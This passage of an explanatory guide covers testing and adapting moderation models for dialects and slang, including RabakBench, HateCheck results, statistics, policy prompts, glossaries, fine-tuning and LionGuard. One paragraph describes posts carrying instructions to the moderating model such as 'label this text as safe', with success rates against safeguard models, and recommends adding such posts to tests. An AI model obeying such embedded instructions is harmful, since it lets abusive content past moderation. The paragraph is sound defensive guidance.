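- The first annotator uses "explicit" for 30 percent of verses and the second for 25 percent. Chance agreement is 0.30 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.60.
- Kappa is (0.85 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) = 0.625.

The annotators therefore achieved about five eighths of the agreement possible beyond chance. Researchers often call values between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial", though this is a convention and not a test of quality.

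Kappa can rank groups of annotators differently than raw agreement does. In the Chicago study, the students agreed about aggression on 94.3 percent of tweets and the experts on only 86.6 percent. But the students hardly ever used the aggression label, so they would have agreed on 92.6 percent of tweets by chance. Their kappa works out to about 0.23, compared with about 0.53 for the experts.

Kappa values from different studies may not be comparable. Muhammad and colleagues report values from 0.46 to 0.81, but they calculated kappa as if chance answers were spread evenly over the categories. For the 100 verses above, that method gives (0.85 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.70 instead of 0.625. Muhammad and colleagues also suspect that selecting likely hateful tweets in advance raised agreement in some languages, probably because it left fewer doubtful cases.

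A high kappa doesn't mean that the labels are correct. Two people who both think "bun" means "high" will agree perfectly about it.

### Letting language models do the labelling

Having several experts label thousands of texts is expensive. For RabakBench, Chua and colleagues asked six trained experts fluent in Singlish to label just 50 texts, then used their labels to choose language models to label the rest. They tested six candidates from 2024 and early 2025, including Llama 3.3, Mistral Small 3 and Amazon's Nova Lite.

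The test left out one expert at a time. For each text, it compared the model's labels and the left-out expert's labels with those of the other five. The model scored a point if its labels were at least as close to the five as the left-out expert's were. The average score over all texts and experts estimates how often the model does at least as well as a randomly chosen expert. Chua and colleagues picked Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each model then answered yes or no for every category on every Singlish text, and the majority answer became the label.

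The three models had kappas of 0.72, 0.69 and 0.68 with the experts' consensus. These are respectable figures, and the experts would not have agreed perfectly with each other either. But 50 texts are too few to learn much about rare slang. If one kind of coded insult occurs in 2 percent of posts, a random sample of 50 has a 36 percent chance of containing no example of it (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36). The kappas may also be slightly too high, because the same 50 texts appear to have been used both to choose the models and to check them.

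Majority voting works best when the models make different mistakes. If three models each mislabel 10 percent of texts independently, the majority is wrong on only 2.8 percent. If all three mislabel the same 10 percent because they all misinterpret a certain word, the vote removes no errors. Language models learn from similar web text, so they probably share some gaps.

Labels of this kind can therefore have the same blind spots that a benchmark is meant to expose, which is also a risk with the Taiwanese dataset. If all three labelling models miss a Singlish insult, the benchmark counts a guard model that catches it as giving a false positive, and scores it below a model that misses the insult.

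RabakBench's labelling models can't share all the blind spots of the 13 systems under test, because they were different models and the benchmark exposed many failures in those systems. The labels are probably good enough to show that a filter with an F1 of 38 percent is much worse than one with 82 percent. They are less suited to comparing two good systems, or to measuring misses on slang that the labelling models may not recognise.

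The team could ask experts to review the texts that the models labelled safe, since any shared misses would be among them. RabakBench has only about 314 of these in Singlish, few enough for two people to read them all. If 30 were harmful, a guard model that made no mistakes would appear to have a false-flag rate of nearly 10 percent on the uncorrected labels.

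## Testing a model on a new variety or genre

Suppose a platform wants to know whether a model can moderate posts in one city's dialect. It has a written rule and people who can label texts, but probably no ready-made benchmark, so it has to build its own test from texts in the dialect and comparable texts in the standard variety, with enough of both to tell a real difference from chance.

### What to put in the test

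Native speakers should write the texts or choose them from real posts. Faisal and colleagues mostly used dialect generated by software, which may not match how people write. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) recommends a testing protocol that includes texts written by native speakers, contrast cases, harmful texts without any telltale words, and separate results for each variety.

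A test of the rule "remove threats of physical harm to a real person" might contain four kinds of text. These invented examples are in standard English, but the platform would need them in the dialect too.

| Kind of text | Example | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Harm with violent words | "I'll kill you after school" | Flag |
| Harm without violent words | "Nice that your sister walks home alone. Pay me by Friday" | Flag |
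| Contrast case | "My mum will kill me after school" | Pass |
| Ordinary post | "Anyone got notes from maths?" | Pass |

A model that reacts only to violent words would get the first and last examples right and the middle two wrong. The platform should report results for each kind of example separately, because the overall score depends on how many of each the platform included.

A test set also needs ordinary posts, which are easy to leave out because they look too simple. Contrast cases are deliberately hard, so they can't measure how often a model flags everyday speech. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), human annotators flagged 2.4 percent of a random set of posts. Gemini 3.5 flagged fewer than 6 percent, while Gemma 3 flagged 28 percent with one set of examples in its prompt and 55 percent with another.

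Some texts also need a note about who is speaking. Sabadin and colleagues cite "don't tell your mum about our chats", which could come from an adult stranger or from an older brother planning a surprise present. A test that includes both cases has to give the model the same information about the sender that it would have on the platform.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) shows one way to write contrast cases. Native speakers with experience of hate-speech research adapted English examples to ten other languages. Idioms such as "murder that beat" needed a local replacement, because a literal translation might mean nothing. The researchers left out reclaimed slurs because most of the languages had no direct equivalents for the English ones. A team testing a new dialect would have to ask the dialect's speakers which words they have reclaimed.

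Most of the 36,582 cases came from templates with gaps for group names or slurs. Templates make it easy to produce many cases, but a model that misclassifies a sentence with one group name will probably misclassify it with every other. Three native speakers checked each case, and the researchers published all the labels, including those that disagreed with the intended answer.

Where possible, the people who write the dialect texts should also write a standard version of each one. If the model fails on both versions, the dialect probably isn't the problem. RabakBench did not include this check.

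The test also needs a human score for comparison. Several native speakers who didn't write the texts or set the labels should judge them under the same rule. Their score is their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of harmful texts they catch and the share of harmless texts they pass. Someone who catches 90 percent and passes 96 percent scores 93 percent. If native speakers score only 70 percent, the texts or the rule may be unclear, and a low score for the model is weak evidence that it misunderstands the dialect.

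Whoever writes the model's instructions should not see the test texts, or they may write instructions that work only for those texts.

### Poor understanding or a badly set threshold?

A model's error rates depend on both its threshold and how well its scores distinguish harmful from harmless text. AUC (area under the curve) helps separate these two effects. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random scores give about 0.5.

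Take an invented model that flags everything above 0.5, and six texts in each of two dialects.

| | Scores of harmless texts | Scores of harmful texts | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect A | 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 | 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 | 9/9 = 1.00 |
| Dialect B | 0.20, 0.60, 0.90 | 0.30, 0.70, 0.80 | 5/9 = 0.56 |

The model flags all three harmless texts in dialect A and two of the three in dialect B, but the errors in A are easier to fix. Every harmful text in A scores above every harmless one, and raising the threshold to 0.7 would remove all the errors. In B, the harmful text scores higher in only five of the nine possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless text. No threshold classifies more than four of B's six texts correctly, so the model itself has to improve.

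An AUC of 1 within each dialect does not guarantee that one threshold will suit both. Borkan and colleagues therefore also compare harmless texts from one group with harmful texts from everyone else. If the harmless texts often score higher than the harmful ones, any common threshold will probably produce false flags for that group.

General-purpose models usually return a verdict instead of a score. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) asked models to choose between option A, "flag", and option B, "do not flag", and used the probability each model gave A as the score. Some companies hide these probabilities, as OpenAI did for gpt-5.4-mini. Without them, a team can report balanced accuracy, which equals AUC when the only possible answers are yes and no.

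### Five systems in eleven languages

In October 2026, Sabadin and colleagues tested much of their protocol on English cases from Röttger and colleagues' original HateCheck and on the ten languages of Multilingual HateCheck. For each language, they used 882 to 973 harmless contrast cases, such as posts that quote hate speech to condemn it, and 138 to 145 hateful statements that contained no slurs, swearing or explicit insults.

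The researchers tested five open systems: a simple list of offensive words, a multilingual toxicity classifier, and three guard models. The guard models were two versions of Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and PolyGuard, with 7 billion. To save time, they ran the guard models on a sample of at least 418 harmless cases in most languages.

The table gives each system's AUC for ranking the hateful statements above the harmless cases. The word list produces no scores, so its column shows balanced accuracy, as does the column for individual native-speaking annotators.

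| Language | Annotators | PolyGuard | Qwen3Guard 8B | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Toxicity classifier | Word list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Dutch | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Spanish | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Portuguese | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Italian | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
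| French | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Polish | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Mandarin | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| German | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Arabic | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system scored 6 to 55 points below the annotators, a gap that chance could not easily explain. The comparison slightly favours the systems, because a badly chosen threshold does not lower a system's AUC, while each annotator had to answer yes or no.

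Annotators were unusually hard to match in English because HateCheck kept only cases on which most annotators agreed, but models also did worse than annotators in 46 of the 50 combinations of model and language outside English. Three of the four exceptions were the guard models in French, which matched or beat the annotators mainly because the annotators called 55 percent of the supposedly harmless cases hateful. The fourth was PolyGuard in Dutch.

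The stronger guard models averaged an AUC of 0.81 in nine of the languages, compared with 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard. They remained close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between the best-served and worst-served language grew from 0.20 for the small model to 0.33 for PolyGuard, even though PolyGuard's training data included both Arabic and Hindi.

The next table gives the percentages of false flags and misses for the two larger guard models in four of the languages.

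| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: false flags | Qwen3Guard 8B: misses | PolyGuard: false flags | PolyGuard: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2 | 8.6 | 60.7 | 0.7 |
| Spanish | 30.5 | 9.3 | 63.5 | 4.3 |
| Arabic | 28.7 | 63.4 | 69.0 | 15.9 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9 | 77.1 | 56.7 | 40.0 |

Both models had their lowest false-flag rate in Hindi, but they also missed more hate in Hindi than in any other language. Someone who looked only at false flags would wrongly conclude that Hindi speakers got the best treatment. The word list, an extreme case, flagged no harmless Hindi because its Hindi entries are in the Devanagari script and could never match text in Latin letters.

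Multilingual HateCheck includes only one variety of each language, so the study can compare languages but not dialects. Its two worst results, for Hindi and Arabic, may still partly reflect non-standard writing. The Hindi is in the Latin letters that many people use informally online, and the Arabic is Egyptian, which differs considerably from the standard Arabic of books and news. Testing the same cases in Devanagari and standard Arabic would show how much this mattered. The toxicity classifier ranked the Hindi texts better than any of the guard models did, so software could make some sense of them. But it also flagged 58 percent of the harmless ones, so it would be a poor replacement for the guard models.

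The researchers also used the guard models outside their intended task. Developers built these models to judge users' requests to a chatbot against a broad safety policy, but the researchers gave them hate-speech examples as if the examples were requests. This may explain some of the false flags. The test did not include general-purpose models, slang or lyrics.

Sabadin founded and runs Tuteliq, which sells software for detecting harmful behaviour in conversations. Harding co-founded it and Kingston advises it, so all three stand to gain if people accept the paper's argument that moderation should judge what a message does instead of how it is worded. They disclosed this, did not test Tuteliq's products, and released the code and each system's outputs so others can check the numbers. The evidence that these systems do worse than native speakers seems fairly solid. The claim that they fail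 because they judge wording is less certain, since a low AUC could have other causes.

### How much of a gap is luck?

Suppose a model misses 10 of 100 harmful texts. The true miss rate could easily be higher or lower than 10 percent, and a Wilson interval gives a plausible range:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of texts and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With p = 0.1 and n = 100, the interval runs from 5.5 to 17.4 percent.

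The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), fails when errors are rare. If a model misses none of 20 harmful texts, the formula gives an interval from 0 to 0, which wrongly implies that the true miss rate must be zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the formula for this reason. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 0 to 16 percent. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends the Wilson interval for yes-or-no results on 15 to 100 texts, based on simulations. Bootstrap intervals, made by repeatedly resampling the test results, were too narrow in almost every case at those sample sizes.

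Comparing many varieties creates another problem, because one will rank last even if the model treats them all equally well. If a model has a true error rate of 10 percent in each of ten varieties and a team tests it on 100 texts in each, the observed rates will typically be off by about √(0.1 × 0.9/100) = 3 percentage points by chance. The highest and lowest of ten such rates are on average about 3.08 times that far apart, which gives an expected gap of 9.2 points. Sabadin and colleagues got the same figure from 20,000 simulations. With 400 texts per variety, the expected gap is still 4.6 points.

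Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show mathematically that common measures of the difference between groups are too high on average, especially when some groups are small. A bootstrap interval around the gap doesn't solve the problem. In simulations by Sabadin and colleagues, 95 percent intervals contained a true gap of 10 points only 64 to 76 percent of the time.

They recommend shuffling the results instead. A program pools the right and wrong verdicts from all varieties, reassigns them at random so that each variety keeps its original number of texts, and records the gap between varieties. After several thousand shuffles, the team can see how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the real one. If the texts come from templates, the program should move all the cases from one template together.

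For the larger Qwen3Guard, the gap in miss rates between Hindi and English was 68.6 points, compared with 23.5 expected by chance, which is strong evidence of unequal protection. The same check weakens the paper's claim that, apart from Hindi, Arabic is the language PolyGuard both over-flags and under-protects the most. PolyGuard did miss far more hate in Arabic than in the nine other languages, but its false-flag rates varied by 12.3 points across all the languages, close to the 12.6 expected by chance.

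Chance could produce such large gaps because the hateful statements came from only about 20 templates per language. This made the gap in miss rates expected by chance about 1.7 times as large as with unrelated sentences. Since that gap shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, the roughly 140 statements gave only about as much precision as 50 unrelated ones (140/1.7² ≈ 48). A small team would do better to write 100 different sentences than to fill 20 templates with ten words each.

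To have an 80 percent chance of detecting one variety with an error rate of 20 percent when the others have 10, a team needs about 200 cases per variety. Detecting a rate of 15 percent takes about 800. The numbers come from Sabadin and colleagues' simulations and hardly change between 5 and 20 varieties. The standard formula for comparing just two varieties gives a similar answer for the 10-point gap:

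(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 0.1² = 196

The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a gap that doesn't exist to 5 percent, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real one at 80 percent. By the same formula, detecting a 20-point gap between rates of 10 and 30 percent takes only about 60 cases per variety.

Harmful and harmless texts need separate samples. A test comparing one dialect with the standard variety needs 200 harmful and 200 harmless texts in each variety, or 800 in total, to detect a 10-point gap in either error rate. Pairing each dialect text with a standard version can reduce this number, because both versions share whatever else makes the text hard to classify.

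If experts can't label that many, a language model can label the rest and the experts can correct for its mistakes. Suppose a labelling model checks a moderator's verdicts on 600 dialect posts and marks 30 percent of them as wrong. Experts then check a random 100 of these posts and find 22 wrong verdicts where the labelling model found 28. The model overstated the error rate by 6 points, so the corrected estimate is 24 percent. Arawjo tested statistical methods based on this idea, called prediction-powered inference, and found that researchers who skip the correction can get false results even when the model's labels agree closely with people's. The team should correct each variety separately, since the labelling model may misread the dialect more often than the standard variety.

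### Several models, several runs

Testing a single model can't show whether its errors come from the dialect or from how the model treats text in general. On the same set of mostly English safety tests, Hu found that Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85 percent of harmless texts and missed 8 percent of harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10 percent and missed 54 percent. A team that tried only Llama on a new dialect might conclude that models over-flag the dialect, when Llama flags most harmless text anyway. If several models from different developers fail on the same text, the team should first check the text's label. If the label is right, the text probably contains something that models in general don't recognize.

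*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Perspective, on more than 1.3 million template sentences about 125 groups. For hostile sentences about "woke people", average scores ranged from 0.417 for OpenAI's moderation service to 0.943 for Mistral's. This gap exaggerates how much the two services disagree, because they use different scales. OpenAI's appeared to flag texts above about 0.40, and Mistral's above about 0.63.

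The systems disagreed more clearly about sentences such as "All [slur] are great people". For slurs against Black people, Claude gave scores between 0.855 and 0.998, while OpenAI's service gave scores between 0.018 and 0.142, far below its own threshold. Some of the disagreement must be about what counts as hate speech, because Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave the general-purpose models no definition. A platform that gives every model the same written rule might find less disagreement. The sentences were artificial and in English, and the models date from 2024 or earlier.

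The same model can also change its answer when asked again. In *A Repeated-Measurement Study for Cultural Analytics of English Song Lyrics*, Smith, Ho and Laux (2026) had five models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, label the same lyrics three times. The models labeled, for example, whether a song's narrator had high self-esteem or was seeking recognition, and none of the labels concerned moderation. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of labels.

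Agreement between a model's own runs was 0.72 to 0.83 for self-esteem, but only 0.47 to 0.68 for seeking recognition. Agreement between different models was lower, at about 0.61 for self-esteem and 0.42 for seeking recognition. A category that depends on subtle interpretation, such as innuendo, might be similarly unstable, but the researchers didn't test this. They also lost more than 53,000 of GPT-4o-mini's answers from the third round and had to generate replacements in 2026, and the results for Claude cover only 1,454 songs.

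Smith and colleagues did not fix the models' temperature, a setting that controls how random their answers are. When Hu made models always choose their most probable answer, error rates varied little across three runs (standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points). Much of the instability with lyrics may therefore come from the temperature setting, although the questions about lyrics were also vaguer than "flag or do not flag".

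A sensible routine is to use the settings planned for the live platform, run every text three times and report how many verdicts change. Three runs on 200 texts still count as only 200 cases, because a model that misreads a phrase once will probably misread it again. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tested models on strategic games and found that uncertainty intervals were typically about four times as wide when they allowed for such repetition as when they ignored it. The team should also record the exact version of each model, since companies have retired or replaced several of the models in the lyrics study.

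## Adapting the model: instructions, glossaries and fine-tuning

If the model makes too many errors in testing, the team can rewrite its instructions, give it a glossary, or train it further on labelled examples. The team should start with the quickest option, since rewriting instructions may take an afternoon and collecting enough labels may take months. It should try its changes on labelled texts outside the test set.

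### A written policy in the prompt

A toxicity classifier has to infer the platform's policy from labelled texts. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative that puts the policy in the prompt, often with examples of texts that do and don't break it. A rule on sexual lyrics might define "explicit" as describing a sexual act in any words. The prompt could then include the line "keep the oven warm, my bread is rising" twice, labelled as explicit after a bedroom scene and as not explicit in a song about a bakery. The two examples show more clearly than the definition that the model should use the surrounding lines.

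Palla and colleagues at Spotify tested how much the wording of a moderation policy affects a model's accuracy. They had GPT-4o-mini sort 2,115 playlist requests into categories such as hate, self-harm and sexual content, and compared its answers with moderators' labels. They reworded the policy several times, trying to keep its content the same. The model was most accurate with a version that used sections and bullet points, and least accurate with a wordy one.

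Two other versions, one with different punctuation and one with shorter phrasing, were almost equally accurate overall, at 78.90 and 78.97 percent. But their accuracy differed within individual categories, so they made different mistakes. A platform that makes minor edits to its policy could therefore start removing different people's posts even if its overall accuracy barely changes.

Palla and colleagues also added facts and examples to the policy in stages. Average accuracy rose, though some categories gained more than others. The wordy version did badly, so the improvement seems to come from the new information, and padding seems to lower accuracy. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and current models may be less sensitive to punctuation. Rerunning the test after every edit and keeping a history of the prompt, as Palla and colleagues recommend, still takes little effort.

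OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models trained specifically to apply written policies. Each takes a policy and a text and returns a verdict with its reasoning. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which models judged each text under several policies at once, and OpenAI counted an answer as correct only if every verdict was right. The larger safeguard model scored 46.3 percent, compared with 32.5 percent for the general-purpose model it was based on and 43.2 percent for GPT-5-thinking.

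The scores are low partly because the test is strict. A model that is right 93 percent of the time on each of ten policies gets all ten right only 48 percent of the time if its errors are independent (0.93^10 ≈ 0.48). The 14-point gain over the original model suggests that training a model to apply policies helps it with policies in general. But this was an internal test, and it did not measure whether the model understood slang.

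OpenAI recommends this approach for harms that change quickly, for subtle subjects, and for developers who have too few examples to train a classifier. It also admits that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better, and that the safeguard models are too slow and expensive to run on everything. In some areas, OpenAI uses small classifiers to choose which texts its internal version reviews. This could fail on slang, because a small classifier that misses a coded threat won't pass it on to the model that might have recognised it.

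A post can also contain instructions meant for the moderating model, such as "label this text as safe". In OpenAI's tests of chat use, user messages got the larger safeguard model to break a developer's rule in about 27 percent of attempts, and the smaller one in about 49 percent. Both did worse than the models they were based on. Moderation prompts differ from chats, so these rates may not carry over, but a team should include a few posts with such instructions in its test.

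Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that a prompt can't replace the discussions in which moderators settle hard cases. Volunteer moderators know their community partly because they read its posts and apply its rules. If a model takes over this work, they may lose that knowledge and may start writing rules that suit the model better than the community. The paper offers no measurements, but the worry seems reasonable for slang, since the volunteers who stop reading posts are the ones who would have noticed a new word.

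### A glossary for unfamiliar words

If the model doesn't know a word, a better-written rule won't help much. Software can compare each post with a glossary and add the matching entries to the prompt.

*From Utterances to Networks* (Wang, Underwood and Sun, 2026) tested whether models can use such entries. The study used 1,333 comments from 23 Reddit communities whose moderators had written glossaries of local slang. Human annotators marked whether each term had its glossary meaning. On a forum about the novels behind *Game of Thrones*, for example, "book!Sansa" means the character Sansa as she appears in the novels, but "book" usually just means a book.

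The researchers gave four small open models the comment, the name of the community and up to two earlier comments in the conversation. In one version of the task, the model judged a single term, given its definition. In the other, it received the community's full glossary and had to find every term used in its slang sense. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

| Model | One term | Full glossary |
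|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 93.4 | 84.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 90.4 | 82.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.6 | 63.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 83.8 | 70.6 |

The two columns are not strictly comparable, because the first counts terms and the second appears to average over comments. But all four models did worse with the full glossary, and Wang and colleagues blame the longer prompts and the models' failure to follow output instructions. A platform should therefore give the model only the entries that match the post, and perhaps ask about them one at a time. This needn't be slow, since Gemma processed 10,000 comments in about four minutes on one GPU when Wang and colleagues supplied only the matching entries.

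The study doesn't show how much the definitions helped, because the models always had them. *LionGuard* (Foo and Khoo, 2024) provides some evidence from a test in which language models from 2023 labelled 200 difficult Singlish texts using several prompts. The models did best with a prompt that combined definitions of offensive Singlish slang, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. Removing the Singaporean context and slang definitions made them less accurate.

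Many slang words also have several senses, and a glossary can't show which one a writer means. *Decoding Islamophobic Discourse* (2025) lists "abdul" as a coded term that extremists use for Muslims. It is also part of many people's names, so a filter that flagged every match would flag the people it was supposed to protect. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a collection of queer slang, suggests that toxicity classifiers misjudge "cunty" because they respond to the misogynistic insult rather than the in-group sense, roughly "fabulous". A glossary entry that gave only the insult might make this worse.

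In *Explain the Flag*, Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026) therefore give the model every sense of a word. They built glossaries of derogatory terms from the online dictionary Wiktionary, with 3,904 entries in English, 1,644 in French and 288 in Greek. The Greek word *adelfí*, for example, can mean "sister" or "nun", but is also a slur for gay men. When a text contains a listed word, a language model uses the entry to determine which sense applies. In a second check, a language model looks for attacks on a group without using the glossary.

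Liartis and colleagues report that this system did better than the second check alone on tweets they had labelled by hand. However, the system flags a text if either check does, so adding the glossary can catch more hate speech but can't remove any of the second check's false flags. A team that mainly wants fewer false flags would need to let the glossary override the model's initial classification, for instance when an entry shows that a word is harmless in context.

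Even a complete glossary entry won't settle whether a slur is reclaimed if the model has no information about the speaker. A glossary also won't help with innuendo made of ordinary words, like the line about the oven. And people can evade a filter by changing their spelling. In *ChineseHarm-Bench*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe Chinese users who replace "mother" in an insult with "piano" because the two sound alike in Chinese. Software that looks for exact matches will miss the new version until someone adds it.

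### Fine-tuning, step by step

Fine-tuning can teach a model patterns that nobody has written down, but it needs many labelled texts, such as several thousand verses that expert annotators have labelled "explicit" or "not explicit".

The team first divides the verses into training, validation and test sets, perhaps 70, 15 and 15 percent. All verses by one artist, or all posts by one social media author, should go into the same set. Otherwise the model can learn that a certain artist's catchphrase usually means "explicit", which will inflate its test score if that artist also appears in the test set. Foo and Khoo kept whole forum threads together, while *LionGuard 2* split its data by date, which also tests the model on newer language.

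Next, the team chooses a base model that already handles the language reasonably well. The team can either add a classification output, which turns the model's internal numbers into a probability that the verse is explicit, or train the model to write the label as text. Writing the label requires no change to the model's structure, while a classification output gives a score that the team can easily compare with a threshold.

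During training, software measures how wrong the model's probabilities are. The usual measure is cross-entropy:

L = −(1/N) Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Here N is the number of verses, y is 1 for an explicit verse and 0 for any other, and p is the model's probability that the verse is explicit. Take three verses:

- An explicit verse with p = 0.9 contributes −ln 0.9 = 0.105.
- A harmless verse with p = 0.2 contributes −ln 0.8 = 0.223.
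- A verse of sexual innuendo, which the experts labelled explicit, has p = 0.1 and contributes −ln 0.1 = 2.303.

The average loss is 0.877, mostly because of the innuendo. The software then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss. If p for the innuendo rises to 0.6 and the other two stay the same, the average falls to 0.280. For a model that writes its label, the loss is the sum of −ln P over the label's tokens, where P is the probability the model gave each correct token.

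The loss on the training set usually keeps falling because the model can eventually memorise the verses, so the team also measures the loss on the validation set after each pass through the data. If the validation loss goes 0.52, 0.41, 0.39, 0.44, the team stops and keeps the version from the third pass. The team uses the test set only after choosing that version, ideally once.

### Cheaper ways to train

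Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes a lot of computing power for a model with billions of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to some of them:

W′ = W + BA

W is a table of weights, and B and A are two much smaller tables whose product has the same shape as W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At a rank of 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so together they contain 131,072 numbers, about 0.8 percent as many as W. A higher rank allows more complicated corrections. *Safe at the Margins* (Lim, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) used a rank of 128 for Singlish.

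LoRA also lets a platform keep one base model and load a different correction for each variety, so training on one variety doesn't affect the others. This works only if the platform can tell which variety a post is in, which would be difficult for short posts and mixed speech.

Training a small classifier on text embeddings takes even less compute. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and an embedding model gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The team runs its labelled texts through an existing embedding model, then trains only the classifier that turns each list into a verdict. This training doesn't change the embedding model, so if that model gives a coded insult and a compliment nearly the same list, the classifier will struggle to separate them.

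The choice of embedding model can determine how well a classifier performs. Foo and Khoo tested the same simple classifier on three embedding models, scoring each by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly its average precision across all levels of recall. BGE Large, a general embedding model, scored 0.819. SingBERT, trained on informal Singlish and Malaysian English, scored 0.194, and HateBERT, trained on offensive Reddit comments, scored 0.083, about what random guessing would achieve. Using a stronger model apparently helped more here than using one trained on the dialect.

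### LionGuard and Singlish

Foo and Khoo built LionGuard, a classifier for moderating Singlish, at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. They collected about 8.9 million comments from a Singaporean forum and local Reddit communities, but few broke their rules. To get enough harmful examples, they drew 69,000 comments from threads that covered controversial topics or contained offensive words. They drew another 69,000 from the rest.

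Experts labelled only the 200 difficult texts described above, which Foo and Khoo used to choose a prompt and three labelling models: GPT-3.5-turbo, Claude 2.0 and PaLM 2. They rejected Llama 2 because it labelled nearly everything unsafe. To train the safe-or-unsafe classifier, they kept the 99,597 texts on which all three models agreed. This probably made the labels more reliable, but it also removed 28 percent of the texts, including many of the ambiguous ones that are most useful for training a moderation model.

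They also paid 95 crowdworkers who understood Singlish to label 11,997 of the texts, three to a text. All three workers agreed on only 52.9 percent of the texts. When the workers all agreed and the language models did too, the two groups gave the same label 94.1 percent of the time. This is reassuring about the easy texts but is little evidence about the rest.

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifiers compared as follows.

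| | LionGuard | OpenAI's moderation service, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Recall | 0.81 | 0.56 |

For every 100 violations, LionGuard would miss 19 and make about 48 false flags, while OpenAI's service would miss 44 and make about 20. LionGuard would therefore miss 25 fewer violations but make about 28 more false flags. This might be worthwhile if a person who understands Singlish reads each flagged post, but not if the platform deletes flagged posts automatically.

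LionGuard also had a larger area under the precision-recall curve than OpenAI's service (0.819 against 0.675), so its advantage did not come only from flagging more text. But the same three language models labelled both the training and test data, so LionGuard was tested on the definition of "unsafe" it had been trained on, while OpenAI's service used its own. Some of the difference must therefore come from the differing definitions rather than from how well each system handled the language.

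The successor, *LionGuard 2*, uses an OpenAI embedding model and was trained on just 26,207 texts. Its classifier outputs separate probabilities for mild and severe violations, and is designed so that the severe probability never exceeds the mild one. In an early trial, the researchers compared this approach with LoRA fine-tuning of Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter guard model.

| | Small classifier on embeddings | Llama Guard 3 with LoRA |
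|---|---|---|
| F1, own test set | 82.9% | 82.1% |
| F1, RabakBench Singlish | 85.8% | 89.8% |
| Training time | 60 seconds on an ordinary processor | 16 hours on a data-centre GPU |

The classifier is small enough to retrain often as slang changes. However, it depends on a closed embedding model from OpenAI, and the team may have to retrain and retest the classifier if OpenAI changes that model.

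The researchers also varied the training data. Training on Singaporean comments alone gave an average F1 of 80.3 percent, compared with 45.3 percent for public English datasets alone and 81.5 percent for both. Machine translations of the comments into Malay and Tamil made the results worse, perhaps because translation weakened the insults. These results are fairly good evidence that authentic local text matters, because the type of classifier stayed the same. But the Singaporean dataset was also much larger, and its labels followed the researchers' own categories, so local language may not explain the whole difference.

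The final version had an F1 of 88.1 percent on RabakBench's Singlish texts, while the best of the other systems reached 69.6 percent. Part of this lead comes from how both datasets were built. The same three language models labelled LionGuard 2's training data and RabakBench, using the same categories. Also, Chua and colleagues chose some of RabakBench's texts because they fooled the first LionGuard and four of the competing systems, but not LionGuard 2.

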